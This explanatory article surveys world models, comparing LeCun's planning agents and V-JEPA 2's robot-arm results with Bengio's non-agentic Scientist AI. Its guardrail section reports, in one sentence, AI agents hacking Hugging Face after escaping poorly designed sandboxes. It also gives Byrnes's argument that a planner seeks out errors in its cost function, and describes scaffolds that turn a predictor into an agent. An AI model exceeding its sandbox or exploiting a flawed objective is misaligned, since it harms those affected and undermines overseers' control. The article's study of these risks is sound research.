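# World models for planning agents and for non-agentic AI: shared components and transfer between the two programmes

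## World models, planners and what non-agentic means

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from a situation and, in some versions, from an action taken in it. Engineers have long written predictive models by hand, such as physics engines and flight simulators, whereas a world model learns regularities from video, sensor readings, records of a robot's movements, or text. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng et al., 2026) traces the current line of work to a 2018 system by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. In that system, one network compressed images into a compact state, another predicted the next state, and a small controller learned to act inside the resulting simulation.

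Yann LeCun wants a world model that a machine can use to plan and act, while Yoshua Bengio wants one that a machine can use to answer questions about the world without having goals of its own. Both research programmes need an accurate account of how the world works, so work done for one may help the other, whether or not the researchers intend it to.

### A cup near the edge of a table

A cup stands near the edge of a kitchen table. Someone who has watched many kitchens might predict that it will probably still be there in a minute, but that a sleeve or a child might knock it down. Prediction in this ordinary sense takes the scene as given, including the people in it.

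Predicting what would happen if a hand pushed the cup five centimetres to the left is a different matter. The push may never take place, and watching does not always reveal what it would do. Suppose that in most recorded kitchens, a hand reaches for a cup near an edge to rescue it. A model trained on those recordings will associate a reaching hand with a cup that survives, so it will be poor at predicting the result of a robot's clumsy push. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) uses the same distinction between predictive correlations and a model of actions and their effects. A world model that takes a proposed action as input and predicts its result is called action-conditioned.

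Choosing the push requires a preference, which predictions alone do not supply. The choice therefore needs two more parts, a cost and a planner. A cost is a number that measures how bad a predicted outcome is, and a planner is a procedure that searches possible actions for those whose predicted outcome has the lowest cost. If the cost is the cup's distance from the middle of the table, the planner uses the world model to predict the outcome of each candidate push, computes the cost of each outcome and selects the push with the lowest cost, which moves the cup to safety. If the sign of the cost is reversed, the same planner with the same world model selects a push that sweeps the cup onto the floor.

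The number of possible action sequences grows quickly as a planner looks further ahead. In *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, Hu (2026) ran simulations with five possible actions per step and a planner that looked three steps ahead, which gives 125 sequences, few enough to try them all. Ten steps would give almost ten million, so planners that look further ahead usually try only a sample of them.

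Authors use "world model" for different things. Wang and colleagues define it as a mapping *T*: *S* × *A* → Π(*S*), from a state and an action to a probability distribution over next states. The output is a distribution because the same push may make a cup slide or tip. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) uses the term more broadly, for a model that may also predict how a scene develops by itself or fill in what the sensors missed. In Bengio's programme, a world model is a system that generates theories, in the form of causal statements, to explain a set of observations. A separate inference machine then uses the weighted theories to give probabilities for answers to questions.

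### Embeddings, and why they collapse

A camera records the cup as a grid of pixels, and a world model could try to predict each pixel of the next image. Video-generating models do roughly this. LeCun objects that most pixels do not matter and many are unpredictable. To plan a drive, one needs to anticipate the other cars but can ignore the position of each leaf on the roadside trees.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns an observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. A predictor network uses the embedding of the part of the data at hand to predict the embedding of a missing or future part. (Bengio's group also calls its proposed model a Predictor, but that model assigns probabilities to statements.) *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) explains how an encoder can learn from this task, using the example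 of a car. The predictor can work out the embedding of the wheels from the embedding of the hood only if the hood's embedding carries the information that this is a car. Random texture on the hood does not help with the prediction, so the task does not train the encoder to keep it.

In a training step for the cup, the encoder turns the current picture into an embedding *z*ₜ. The predictor network *g* takes *z*ₜ and the push *a*ₜ and predicts the next embedding. The encoder then turns the actual next picture from the camera into *z*ₜ₊₁. Training adjusts the networks to shrink the squared distance ‖*g*(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *z*ₜ₊₁‖².

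In this procedure, the encoder produces the target as well as the input, so training can reduce the error by making the target easier to predict. If the encoder gives every picture the same embedding, whether it shows a standing cup, a broken cup or an empty table, the predictor network only has to output that embedding, and the error is zero. This is called representation collapse. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) describes the result for an action-conditioned model as perfect prediction with no useful representation of the state. A model that predicts pixels does not have the problem in this form, because training does not change the picture it has to predict.

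Builders of these models therefore add some protection. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), the best-known model of the family, takes its targets from a second copy of the encoder. The copy's weights are a slow moving average of the first encoder's weights, and the training signal cannot flow back through the copy. VICReg keeps the variance of each number in the embedding above a threshold and pushes the numbers to be independent of one another. LeWorldModel, a smaller and more recent system, penalises embeddings whose overall distribution strays from a Gaussian. Contrastive methods push the embeddings of unrelated inputs apart, but in 2022 Meta AI considered this impractical for long embeddings.

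An embedding that has not collapsed can still be a bad basis for choosing actions. The planner usually scores actions by the distance between the predicted embedding and the goal's embedding, and the protections against collapse don't make that distance meaningful. Hu tested this with a simulated cup that could slide, which a later push can undo, or tip over, which is irreversible. Hu changed only the encoder's training objective and kept the encoder design, predictor network and data the same. With a moving-average target, VICReg or LeWorldModel's penalty, the embeddings mixed tipped cups with upright ones. Systems trained with the last two still planned well when the goal was three steps away. At forty steps, planning with the three standard methods failed in 38 to 52% of trials, mostly through irreversible events.

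Hu's remedy is a directional distance, the sum over all coordinates of max(0, *y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ), which can be small from *x* to *y* and large from *y* to *x*. The encoder learns it contrastively, by picking out from a set of candidate states the one that came later in the same recording. This method kept the failure rate for the cup near zero. The cup environment uses 32 by 32 pixel images and random actions, so the results are weak evidence about large video models. But the mechanism behind the failures is general, because an encoder that places images by visual similarity need not separate what an agent can undo from what it cannot.

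*AVL-JEPA* (2026) describes a subtler loss. It argues that existing protections act on global statistics such as variance, and that an encoder can satisfy them while dropping information about how things move and affect one another. This would hurt a planner as much as a system meant only to answer questions about causes.

### Agency as a matter of degree

Economists and computer scientists usually define a rational agent as something that acts as if it had beliefs and preferences and maximised its expected utility. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) starts from this definition but notes that real agents only approximate it. The paper describes agency through three properties, which systems can have in varying degrees.

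Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and to reason with it. Affordances are means of acting. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the examples of a scale, which can only display weights, and a language model with internet access, which can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and to favour behaviour that serves them. More exactly, a system is goal-directed if it breaks the symmetry between two outcomes by favouring one when nothing else separates them. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours a win over a loss. A classifier that learns only to match the frequencies in its data is not goal-directed, but it acquires a slight preference if its designers count errors on one class double.

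In the kitchen, the cost function scores a cup on the table differently from a cup on the floor. On this account, the action-conditioned world model contributes intelligence to a robot, the cost function and the planner make it goal-directed, and the arm gives it affordances. Any one of these can be removed without removing the others.

Here, a non-agentic system is one that answers or predicts without choosing its outputs to bring about a preferred state of the world. It may still predict agents. To predict whether a child will grab a cup, for example, it should take account of what the child wants, but it need not want anything itself. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases its programme on this difference between honestly predicting agents and being an agent that shapes its predictions to influence events.

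It is less settled how much safety follows from weakening one of the three properties. The 2025 paper claims that loss of control to an AI requires all three, so eliminating any one would mitigate most categories of that risk. Fornasiere and colleagues write more cautiously that removing one "substantially reduces" the risks. Both arguments are conceptual and have no experimental support. The Scientist AI design limits both affordances and goal-directedness for redundancy, and lets intelligence grow.

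The group's own writing raises two difficulties. First, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that a computer with no arm and no internet connection still has affordances through the people who read its output. For example, a parent who reads that the cup will probably fall gets up and moves it. Second, a language model trained only to match the distribution of human text has no goals by the group's definition, but a programmer can write ordinary code around it, known as a scaffold, that puts a goal into each prompt and carries out whatever action the model's text describes. The resulting system pursues a goal even though the model's weights haven't changed, so a non-agentic component can be part of an agentic system.

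### Two programmes and dual use

LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, a company that builds world models and reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). The kind of system he wants, which he calls objective-driven AI, chooses actions at run time by minimising explicit costs over a world model's predictions. AMI Labs presents action-conditioned world models as a way for agentic systems to predict the consequences of their actions and to plan, so agency is the declared purpose. Some trained models control robot arms.

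Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. LawZero is developing the Scientist AI, whose Predictor would assign probabilities to statements about the world and would never be rewarded in training for the effects of its answers. LawZero expects to use it to speed up research and as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action or answer when the predicted probability of harm is too high. The programme is at an earlier stage than LeCun's. The case for the Scientist AI so far rests mostly on argument, while LeCun's programme also has results from robots. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing from NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale. The formal safety argument from the same month gives only a list of requirements for one central step, the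 conversion of raw text into attributed statements.

World models are dual-use in the narrow sense that the same component can serve an agent or a system meant not to be one. In biology and arms control, the term usually means that the same knowledge can serve peaceful and harmful ends, but here neither use is harmful in itself. A robot that puts cups away is an agent, and a question-answering system with no goals could help somebody design a weapon. An engineer can take the world model out of a robot, discard the cost function and the planner, and use it only to predict what a push would do. Bengio and colleagues describe the reverse, in which a user repeatedly asks the Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal and has a program carry out the answers. The guarantees in their 2026 safety argument cover goals that might arise inside the Predictor, but they state that these guarantees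 do not rule out its use as part of an agentic system.

The finding that a component could serve both planning agents and non-agentic AI is weak, because computer chips and linear algebra could too. We can make it more precise by asking what is transferred, how much must be added to adapt it for the other use, and who can adapt it.

Researchers in one programme may reuse trained weights, a training method, a dataset, a benchmark or only an idea from the other. Reusing trained weights saves them the cost of training. Reusing an idea such as directed distance saves them some thinking, but they still have to find the data and pay for the computers.

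The additions are varying amounts of data, computation and engineering. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than a million hours of internet video, and adding less than 62 hours of robot video enabled it to plan for a robot arm. For a system that already answers questions about actions in words, the addition might be a short program that asks it about possible actions and then acts on the answers. Such a program may be easy to write but produce a poor agent, so the size of an addition is only meaningful alongside the agent's performance.

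Who can make the change depends mostly on access. Anyone with the hardware can modify a model whose weights can be downloaded. If the developer keeps the weights and only lets users send questions, users can still build a loop around the answers unless the developer notices and blocks them. For this reason, Fornasiere and colleagues accept that access to the Scientist AI would need to be restricted and regulated. These limits would apply to outsiders, but LawZero itself could still build the agent.

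## LeCun's 2022 design for objective-driven AI

The world model, cost and planner in the kitchen example are a simplified version of a larger design. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) sets out six modules that together should let a machine work out how to do a task it has never practised. LeCun calls the work a position paper, credits other researchers with almost all of its ideas and reports no experiments. Control engineers have used the core method, choosing actions with a predictive model, since the 1950s under the name model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, the machine learns the predictive model and part of the cost, and it plans over embeddings.

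### One decision, step by step

Suppose someone asks a household robot to move the cup from the table to the sink. The configurator sets up the other modules for this task, for example by giving more weight to a cost that falls as the cup nears the sink. The perception module, an encoder, turns the camera image *x* into an embedding *s*₀. The actor, which contains the planner, proposes a sequence of arm movements.

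The world model predicts the state after the first movement, takes that prediction as the starting point for the second movement, and continues to the end of the sequence. The cost module gives every predicted state a number. The actor then changes the movements to bring the total down, and the cycle repeats until it has found a cheap sequence. For *n* movements, the problem is to find

min over *a*₀, …, *a*ₙ₋₁ of Σₜ₌₁ⁿ *C*(*s*ₜ), where *s*₀ = Enc(*x*) and *s*ₜ₊₁ = Pred(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

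Enc stands for the perception module, Pred for the world model and *C* for the cost. Because the sum covers every step, it includes the cost of intermediate states as well as the final one. For example, a fast plan that swings the full cup over a laptop might have costs of 1, 8 and 0, while a slow plan that goes around it has costs of 3, 2 and 1. The fast plan ends in the better state, but the agent chooses the slow one because its total cost is 6 rather than 9.

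Because all the modules are differentiable, the actor can calculate whether slightly more or less of each movement would lower the total. This method fails where outcomes change abruptly, as when a cup either tips or stays upright. LeCun suggests other search methods for such cases, including dynamic programming and tree search, but does not choose among them.

The robot carries out only the first movement or the first few. It then takes a new picture and plans again, so it can correct a bad prediction about the tenth step before reaching that step. The short-term memory stores the states and their costs for later training.

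Planning like this is slow, and the design has only one world model, which can serve one task at a time. LeCun therefore adds a faster mode, in which a policy network maps the current state directly to an action. The network learns by copying action sequences that the planner has found, much as a driver's deliberate movements become habit. It uses neither the world model nor the cost when it acts, so if engineers later added a cost term, its behaviour would not change until someone retrained it.

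Long tasks need more than one level of planning. To get to work, a person plans to reach the station and catch a train, and only later plans how to open the front door. LeCun's world model therefore has a higher level that predicts further ahead in less detail. The "actions" at that level are conditions that the lower level has to satisfy. The configurator is meant to find suitable subgoals, but LeCun does not specify how, and he calls the configurator the most mysterious module of the proposal.

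### The intrinsic cost and the critic

The cost of a state has a fixed part and a learned part:

*C*(*s*) = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ IC*ᵢ*(*s*) + Σⱼ *v*ⱼ TC*ⱼ*(*s*).

The IC terms form the intrinsic cost, which engineers fix in advance and training cannot change. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for overloaded limbs, dangerous heat and low energy reserves, as well as social terms, such as one for pain in people nearby. The TC terms form the critic, a network that predicts the future intrinsic cost. The configurator sets the weights *u*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ.

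The critic can account for costs that arise beyond the planning horizon. A planner that looks ten seconds ahead, for example, would not predict the harm in setting off with a nearly flat battery. Training takes an old state *s*ₜ from memory, looks up the intrinsic cost *k* steps later, and adjusts the critic to reduce (IC(*s*ₜ₊ₖ) − TC(*s*ₜ))². If a low battery has often left the robot stranded, the critic learns to assign a high cost as soon as the battery is low. The lecture notes *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) compare changes in the critic to the influence of culture, norms and other people, and the intrinsic cost to basic needs such as hunger.

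LeCun wants the intrinsic cost fixed so that the machine cannot drift towards bad behaviour. But the configurator can still change the cost's weights, and LeCun warns that complex changes could make the basic drives, including any safety terms, hard to control. He would rather put the flexibility into the critic.

A second weakness is that the intrinsic cost takes an embedding as its input, so it may score the same kitchen differently if the encoder keeps learning. A robot builder who swaps in a better encoder from another programme would also have to recheck the cost, and probably refit it.

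### What a system that only predicts would keep

Much of the design could serve a system that answers questions about what will happen and never acts.

| Module | Its work in the agent | In a system that only predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Turns sensor readings into an embedding | Unchanged |
| World model | Fills in missing parts of the state and predicts later states | Unchanged, except that it needs no model of the agent's own body |
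| Short-term memory | Keeps states and their costs | Kept, without the costs |
| Intrinsic cost | Scores how bad a state is for the agent | Absent |
| Critic | Forecasts the intrinsic cost | Absent, though the same training could forecast any other quantity |
| Actor | Searches over actions and over unknowns, and trains the policy network | Only the search over unknowns remains |
| Configurator | Chooses subgoals and adjusts the other modules | At most, adjusts the modules to the question |

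The unknowns that the actor searches over are values of a latent variable, an extra input that the world model can take. Observations rarely determine what happens next, and the latent variable represents whatever they leave open. In LeCun's example, a car approaches a fork in the road, and the latent variable is 0 if the car goes left and 1 if it goes right. A forecaster runs the model with each value and reports two possible futures.

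If the agent controls the car, left and right are actions. The planner runs the same model with the same two values and keeps the value that gives the lower cost. LeCun writes that there is "no conceptual difference between an action and a latent variable", since the actor has to explore both. Given a cost function, going from forecasting to choosing could take one line of code that picks the minimum.

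However, the two uses require different things from the model. A forecaster should weight left and right by how often drivers turn each way. A planner doesn't use those frequencies and may choose a movement that rarely occurs in the training data, where predictions are likely to be poor. For example, the model trained on hands that rescue cups would likely predict the effect of a robot's clumsy push poorly. A world model from a purely predictive programme might therefore need more data on unusual actions before a planner could rely on it.

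A system can minimise something without being an agent. LeCun uses the word "energy" both for the agent's cost and for the prediction error of a JEPA. Once the car has taken one of the roads, a JEPA can search for the latent value that gives the smallest prediction error. This search is a way to infer which road the car took, and it does not aim to change the world.

Training data are harder to separate from agency. LeCun thinks a machine can learn a great deal from watching. In a September 2026 keynote, reproduced in Chinese in Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the senses, roughly as much as all public text on the internet. But the 2022 paper leaves open how much a machine can learn about how the world works without acting. An agent can act and observe the effects, and LeCun proposes including a curiosity term in the intrinsic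 cost so that the agent explores situations its world model predicts badly. A non-agentic programme could still train on recordings of other people's robots. If acting turns out to be essential, such a programme would depend on agents for its data, even if its own system contained none.

### What LeCun wants the world model for

In his 2022 paper, LeCun presents the architecture as a way "to construct autonomous intelligent agents". He adds that such agents will inevitably have an equivalent of emotions, because a cost function drives their behaviour.

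In an April 2026 lecture, LeCun defined a world model more narrowly than he had in 2022, when his definition did not require an action. According to Brown University (2026), he described it as a system that predicts the next state from the current state and "an action that you imagine taking". By then he was executive chairman of AMI Labs. An interview in *AI for the Real World* by Gamble, an investor in AMI Labs, also presents the company's world models as a way to predict the consequences of actions, and the September keynote added planning sequences of actions towards a goal. Before the company existed, when LeCun was still at Meta, he said in a May 2025 interview, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI.

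LeCun does see a use for learned models that only predict. In the published conversation *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss networks that predict turbulent flow at a coarse scale, where a full simulation would be too slow. An engineer doesn't need an actor or intrinsic cost to find the lift and drag on a wing. These models are specialised, though, and LeCun intends his general world model for agents.

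AMI Labs says its systems should understand the real world, have persistent memory, reason and plan, and be controllable and safe. These aims match the 2022 modules fairly closely. The company says it will work with academic researchers through open publications and open source. It names industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare as applications. Products in some of these areas may only give advice. For example, a wearable device that warns its owner about a fall could use the perception module and the world model but leave the decision to the owner.

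### Guardrail costs and the search for loopholes

LeCun argues that explicit objectives make such machines controllable. LeCun (2024) says language models are bad at behaving properly because they mimic behaviour from their training data. A planner can instead work under guardrail costs, such as a high cost for moving a knife near a person, and AMI Labs promises planning "subject to safety guardrails". Byrnes (2023) raises the main objection in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, arguing that nobody yet knows which cost terms to write. Byrnes imagines that people label video frames for joy, pain and praise, and that engineers train a network on the labels, freeze it and make it part of the intrinsic cost. Such a network will misjudge some unfamiliar situations. Freezing it stops the cost from drifting but also preserves these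 errors, and a search for the lowest-cost plan tends to find them. Suppose the cost is right about 999 plans but wrongly rates one disastrous plan as the best. A random choice would pick that plan about once in a thousand tries, but the planner picks it every time. Byrnes's own example is a machine that keeps people on a heroin drip, where they are joyful and full of praise.

How much this matters depends on how many plans the machine can consider. Byrnes is mainly worried about systems that could invent new technology, and he calls the problem open, not insoluble. Engineers can test most of what a cup-moving arm might do, but even there a cost function can miss important differences. In Hu's simulation, embedding distances failed to separate tipped cups from upright ones. A guardrail that is only one term in a weighted sum raises the total cost of a harmful plan, but the planner can still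 choose that plan if the other terms are low enough. To rule the plan out, engineers would need a hard constraint, and the planner would still depend on the world model to predict the harm.

LeCun remains unworried. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called recent incidents with AI agents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain such agents. In one of these incidents, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun said. This description is close to Byrnes's fear about a planner with the wrong cost function. A better sandbox would limit the damage such a planner could do but wouldn't correct its cost function.

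## V-JEPA 2: from watching video to moving a robot arm

Researchers at Meta, including LeCun, have built parts of the machine proposed in LeCun's 2022 paper in the V-JEPA models. The original V-JEPA, introduced in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), learned from video solely by predicting embeddings, and it was particularly good at tasks that depend on fine motion. V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, was trained on eleven times as many videos and added a second training stage, after which a planner could use the model to control a robot arm.

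Only the second stage involves actions, and the team published the data, parameters and results for both stages. V-JEPA 2 is therefore the clearest measured case of a passive predictor becoming part of a system that acts. The developers intended this from the start. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) presents the model as a step towards useful AI agents in the physical world.

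### Stage one: filling in the hidden parts of a clip

For most of stage one, the training examples are four-second clips of 16 frames. The software cuts each clip into blocks two frames long and 16 by 16 pixels across, for a total of 2,048 blocks at the usual resolution. It then hides large regions of the clip. Each region stays hidden for the whole clip, so the network can't fill it in by copying the same spot from an earlier frame.

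The encoder *E* receives only the visible blocks *x*. The predictor network *P* receives the resulting embeddings, along with markers Δ for the hidden positions, and predicts the embeddings of the hidden blocks. Training minimises

‖*P*(Δ, *E*(*x*)) − sg(*Ē*(*y*))‖₁,

where *y* is the complete clip, *Ē* is the slowly averaged copy of the encoder, sg blocks the training signal through that copy, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. Only the hidden blocks count towards the loss.

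Suppose a hidden region contains a hand and a cup, and the visible forearm next to it moves left. To predict the hidden embeddings well, the network has to use regularities in how arms, hands and cups move together. But the formula doesn't include actions, so this model can't predict what a particular push would do.

The training data consist of more than a million hours of video and a million still images, each image repeated for 16 frames to make a motionless clip. The videos include YouTube tutorials, recordings of human activities and short first-person clips of people handling objects. Because the largest source was uneven, the team cut it into 316 million scenes, grouped them by similarity and kept the 115 million in groups that also contained videos from established research datasets. In a test with a smaller model, this filtering raised average accuracy by 1.4 points. The largest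 encoder has about a billion parameters, and the predictor has 22 million.

Stage one is "action-free" in the sense that the data contain no motor commands. The people in the videos are constantly doing things, and much of what the encoder learns about cups comes from footage of people picking them up.

### What the model could do before it saw a robot

To find out what the embeddings contain, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a small classifier on top of it. On Something-Something v2, a set of video clips that the classifier must sort by motion, it reached 77.3% accuracy. The best rival video encoder they tested reached 69.7%, and DINOv2, a strong encoder for still images, reached 50.7%. The advantage is specific to motion. On ImageNet, where the task is to name the object in a photograph, V-JEPA 2 scored 85.1% and the image encoder SigLIP2 scored 88.0%. The encoders had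 different training data, and V-JEPA 2's included Something-Something's training videos without their labels, so the differences in accuracy can't be attributed to the JEPA objective alone.

The action anticipation test is closer to forecasting. Epic-Kitchens-100 contains 100 hours of cooking, filmed from the cook's point of view in 45 kitchens. The model receives the video up to one second before an action begins and must predict the action from 3,568 verb-noun combinations. For this test, the team also used the stage-one predictor network, which predicted the embedding of the frame one second ahead. The correct action was among the model's top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged over action types. The previous best system, which used a language model and had eight billion parameters, scored 27.6%. In one clip, the model's top prediction, "wash sink", was correct, and it also proposed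 "turn on water", a reasonable prediction with a tap in view. Its accuracy drops when it predicts further ahead.

At this point the system predicts what agents will do but cannot act and has no cost function or planner, so it is non-agentic by the definition used here. The team also built a question-answering system by connecting the encoder to an eight-billion-parameter language model and training the combination on 88.5 million pairs of text with images or videos. This system scored 84.0% on PerceptionTest, a benchmark of questions about short videos, which was the best result for a model of its size.

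Along with V-JEPA 2, Meta released CausalVQA, a benchmark that includes questions about what would have happened in a video if something had been different. Large video-language models did increasingly well on questions about what had happened, but still struggled with what could have happened and what might happen next. Those last two kinds of question matter most for choosing an action or getting advice about one.

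### Stage two: a new predictor network that takes actions

For the second stage, the team froze the encoder's weights and replaced the predictor with a new network of about 300 million parameters, nearly fourteen times as many as the old one. They call the resulting action-conditioned model V-JEPA 2-AC. It reuses what the encoder learned about representing scenes in the first stage, but the network that predicts what happens next was trained only on robot data.

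Those data come from Droid, an open collection of recordings in which people steer a Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper by remote control at a table. Each recording includes the gripper's state as seven numbers, three for position, three for orientation and one for how far it is open. An action is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next, a quarter of a second later. The team used no task labels, rewards or information about whether an attempt had succeeded. It kept the failed attempts, which show the effects of a movement as well as successful ones do.

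After discarding recordings shorter than four seconds, the team had just under 62 hours from about 23,000 attempts. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), a later Meta paper with some of the same authors, reports about 26 hours. The lower figure may count only four seconds from each attempt, which would come to roughly 26 hours.

The encoder turns each frame into a grid of 16 by 16 embeddings with 1,408 numbers each, about 360,000 numbers in all. The predictor network receives the frames, gripper states and actions so far and predicts the grid for the next frame. Its training adds two losses together. The first covers the 15 transitions in a clip:

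*L*₁ = (1/15) Σₖ ‖*P*((*a*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *z*ₜ) for *t* ≤ *k*) − *z*ₖ₊₁‖₁.

Here *a* is an action, *s* a gripper state and *z* the encoder's embedding of a real frame. Every prediction starts from real frames, so a mistake about the fourth frame has no effect on the prediction of the fifth. A planner that looks several steps ahead doesn't have this luxury, so the second loss makes the network predict two steps in a row from its own output:

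*L*₂ = ‖*P*(*a*₁, *a*₂; *s*₁, *z*₁) − *z*₃‖₁.

Since the encoder no longer changes, training can't reduce these losses by making the targets easier.

To see what V-JEPA 2-AC had learned, the team trained a separate decoder that turns its embeddings back into blurry pictures. They then gave the model the same sequence of arm movements twice, once with the gripper closed around a cup and once with it open. In the first prediction the cup moves with the arm, and in the second it stays where it is. On its own, V-JEPA 2-AC only predicts what would happen if the arm made those movements, without a planner or a goal.

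### Planning one movement

The task enters as a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns this goal image into an embedding *z*_g and the current camera image into *z*ₖ. The cost of a sequence of *T* movements is the distance between the predicted final state and the goal:

*C*(*a*₁, …, *a*_T) = ‖*P*(*a*₁, …, *a*_T; *s*ₖ, *z*ₖ) − *z*_g‖₁.

The planner uses the cross-entropy method to find movements that score well. It draws random movements from a normal distribution, predicts and scores their results, and keeps the best few. It then moves the centre of the distribution to their average, sets its width to their spread, and repeats the process with samples from this narrower distribution.

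In a simplified example, an embedding has only two numbers, which track how far right the gripper is and how high it is, in centimetres. The current image gives (0, 6) and the goal image gives (8, 2). The predictor network adds a movement to the current embedding. The planner draws six movements around (0, 0), keeps the best two, and then draws six more.

| Round 1: movement | Predicted embedding | Cost | Round 2: movement | Predicted embedding | Cost |
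|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−5, 3) | (−5, 9) | 20 | (5, −6) | (5, 0) | 5 |
| (−2, −4) | (−2, 2) | 10 | (7, −5) | (7, 1) | 2 |
| (1, 6) | (1, 12) | 17 | (4, 0) | (4, 6) | 8 |
| (3, 1) | (3, 7) | 10 | (8, −2) | (8, 4) | 2 |
| (4, −5) | (4, 1) | 5 | (9, 1) | (9, 7) | 6 |
| (8, 1) | (8, 7) | 5 | (6, −1) | (6, 5) | 5 |

The best two movements in the first round are (4, −5) and (8, 1). Their average is (6, −2), which has a cost of 4, and each differs from it by 2 centimetres horizontally and 3 vertically. The second round samples movements around (6, −2), with those distances as the spread in each direction. The average of its best two movements is (7.5, −3.5), which has a cost of 1. If the planner stops here, the arm moves 7.5 centimetres to the right and 3.5 down.

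If the prediction was a little off, the new camera image might give (6, 3) instead of (7.5, 2.5). The planner then starts again from the new image and finds a movement close to (2, −1). Replanning from each new image is the model-predictive control in LeCun's design.

The planner samples 800 possible movements per round, keeps the best 10 and runs 10 rounds, so it makes 8,000 predictions before each movement. The team limited a movement to about 13 centimetres, because the training data contain few larger ones and the model predicts them less reliably. In the tests, the planner planned only one movement ahead.

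Neither the cost function nor the planner has trained parameters. Once the action-conditioned predictor exists, a programmer can make the system goal-directed by adding only a distance formula, a sampling loop and a photograph of the goal.

The agent has the perception, world model and actor's search of the 2022 design, but no intrinsic cost, critic or configurator, and a person chooses its goals. Its planning cost depends only on the predicted end state, so a movement that carried a full cup over a laptop would incur no extra penalty if the resulting picture resembled the goal.

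### Tests in two laboratories

Assran and colleagues used the same weights to control Franka arms in two laboratories, neither of which appears in Droid. They collected no data there and did no task-specific training. Each robot's only view of the table came from a single uncalibrated low-resolution camera. The simplest task was to move the gripper to a place shown in a photograph, and in each of three trials the gripper came within 4 centimetres of the goal.

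In the harder tasks, the robot had to grasp a cup or a box, carry it, or pick it up and place it somewhere else. The team compared V-JEPA 2 with two other systems. Octo, which maps images directly to movements, had learned by imitating more than a million recorded attempts, and the team trained it further on all of Droid. Cosmos is a seven-billion-parameter model that generates video. The team also trained it further on Droid and gave it the same kind of planner as V-JEPA 2, but tested it in only one laboratory. Each laboratory ran ten trials per task.

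| Task | Octo, both laboratories | V-JEPA 2-AC, both laboratories | Cosmos, second laboratory | V-JEPA 2-AC, second laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a place | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp the cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp the box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Carry the cup | 15% | 75% | not reported | 60% |
| Carry the box | 70% | 75% | not reported | 70% |
| Pick and place the cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
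| Pick and place the box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

With ten trials, an observed success rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate of about 49% to 94%. The advantage with the cup is large enough to remain clear despite this uncertainty, but V-JEPA 2-AC and Octo performed almost equally when carrying the box. Oddly, the robot succeeded at picking up and placing the box far more often than at grasping it, although placing requires grasping. The two tasks used different goal images, which may partly explain this.

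For pick-and-place, a person had divided the task into three stages. The robot received a photograph of the gripper holding the object, another of the object near its destination and a third of the finished result. The planner worked towards the first for 4 movements, the second for 10 and the third for 4. A planner that looks only one movement ahead needs the intermediate photographs, because reaching for a cup doesn't necessarily make the scene look more like the final photograph, where the cup is somewhere else.

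Predicting embeddings made planning much faster than generating video. On one graphics card, V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose a movement. Cosmos took four minutes and tried only a tenth as many movements, so each prediction took about 150 times as long. At these speeds, planning an 18-movement pick-and-place takes about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and more than an hour with Cosmos. Sixteen seconds is still too slow for handling objects that move on their own, such as a rolling cup.

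### Camera positions, short horizons and goal images

The robot receives commands such as "5 centimetres along the *y* axis", and the model has to infer the direction of that axis from the camera image alone. Often the robot's base isn't in view, so the image doesn't contain enough information to determine the direction. The team tried several camera positions by hand until it found one that worked, then kept the camera there for all the experiments.

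The team also measured the problem by recording 200 random movements at each of several camera positions and comparing them with the movements that the model inferred from the pictures before and after. The real movements were about 5 centimetres long, and the inferred ones were off by an average of 1.6 centimetres. Most of the error was a rotation, which changed almost linearly with the position of the camera. In principle, a robot could make random movements, calculate the rotation from them and correct for it, but the team did not do this in its tests. The same fault would affect a system with no goals, which would give a slightly wrong direction if asked which way a push would send the cup.

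When the planner looks further ahead, it has more action sequences to search, and errors in each prediction carry over into the next. In the team's example, the predicted cup was slightly lower than the real one after a few steps.

Goal images are awkward outside a laboratory, because someone has to photograph a result that doesn't exist yet. The team suggests training a model that embeds written goals in the same space as images. Work on JEPAs with language has begun. For example, *VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2026) predicts the embeddings of texts.

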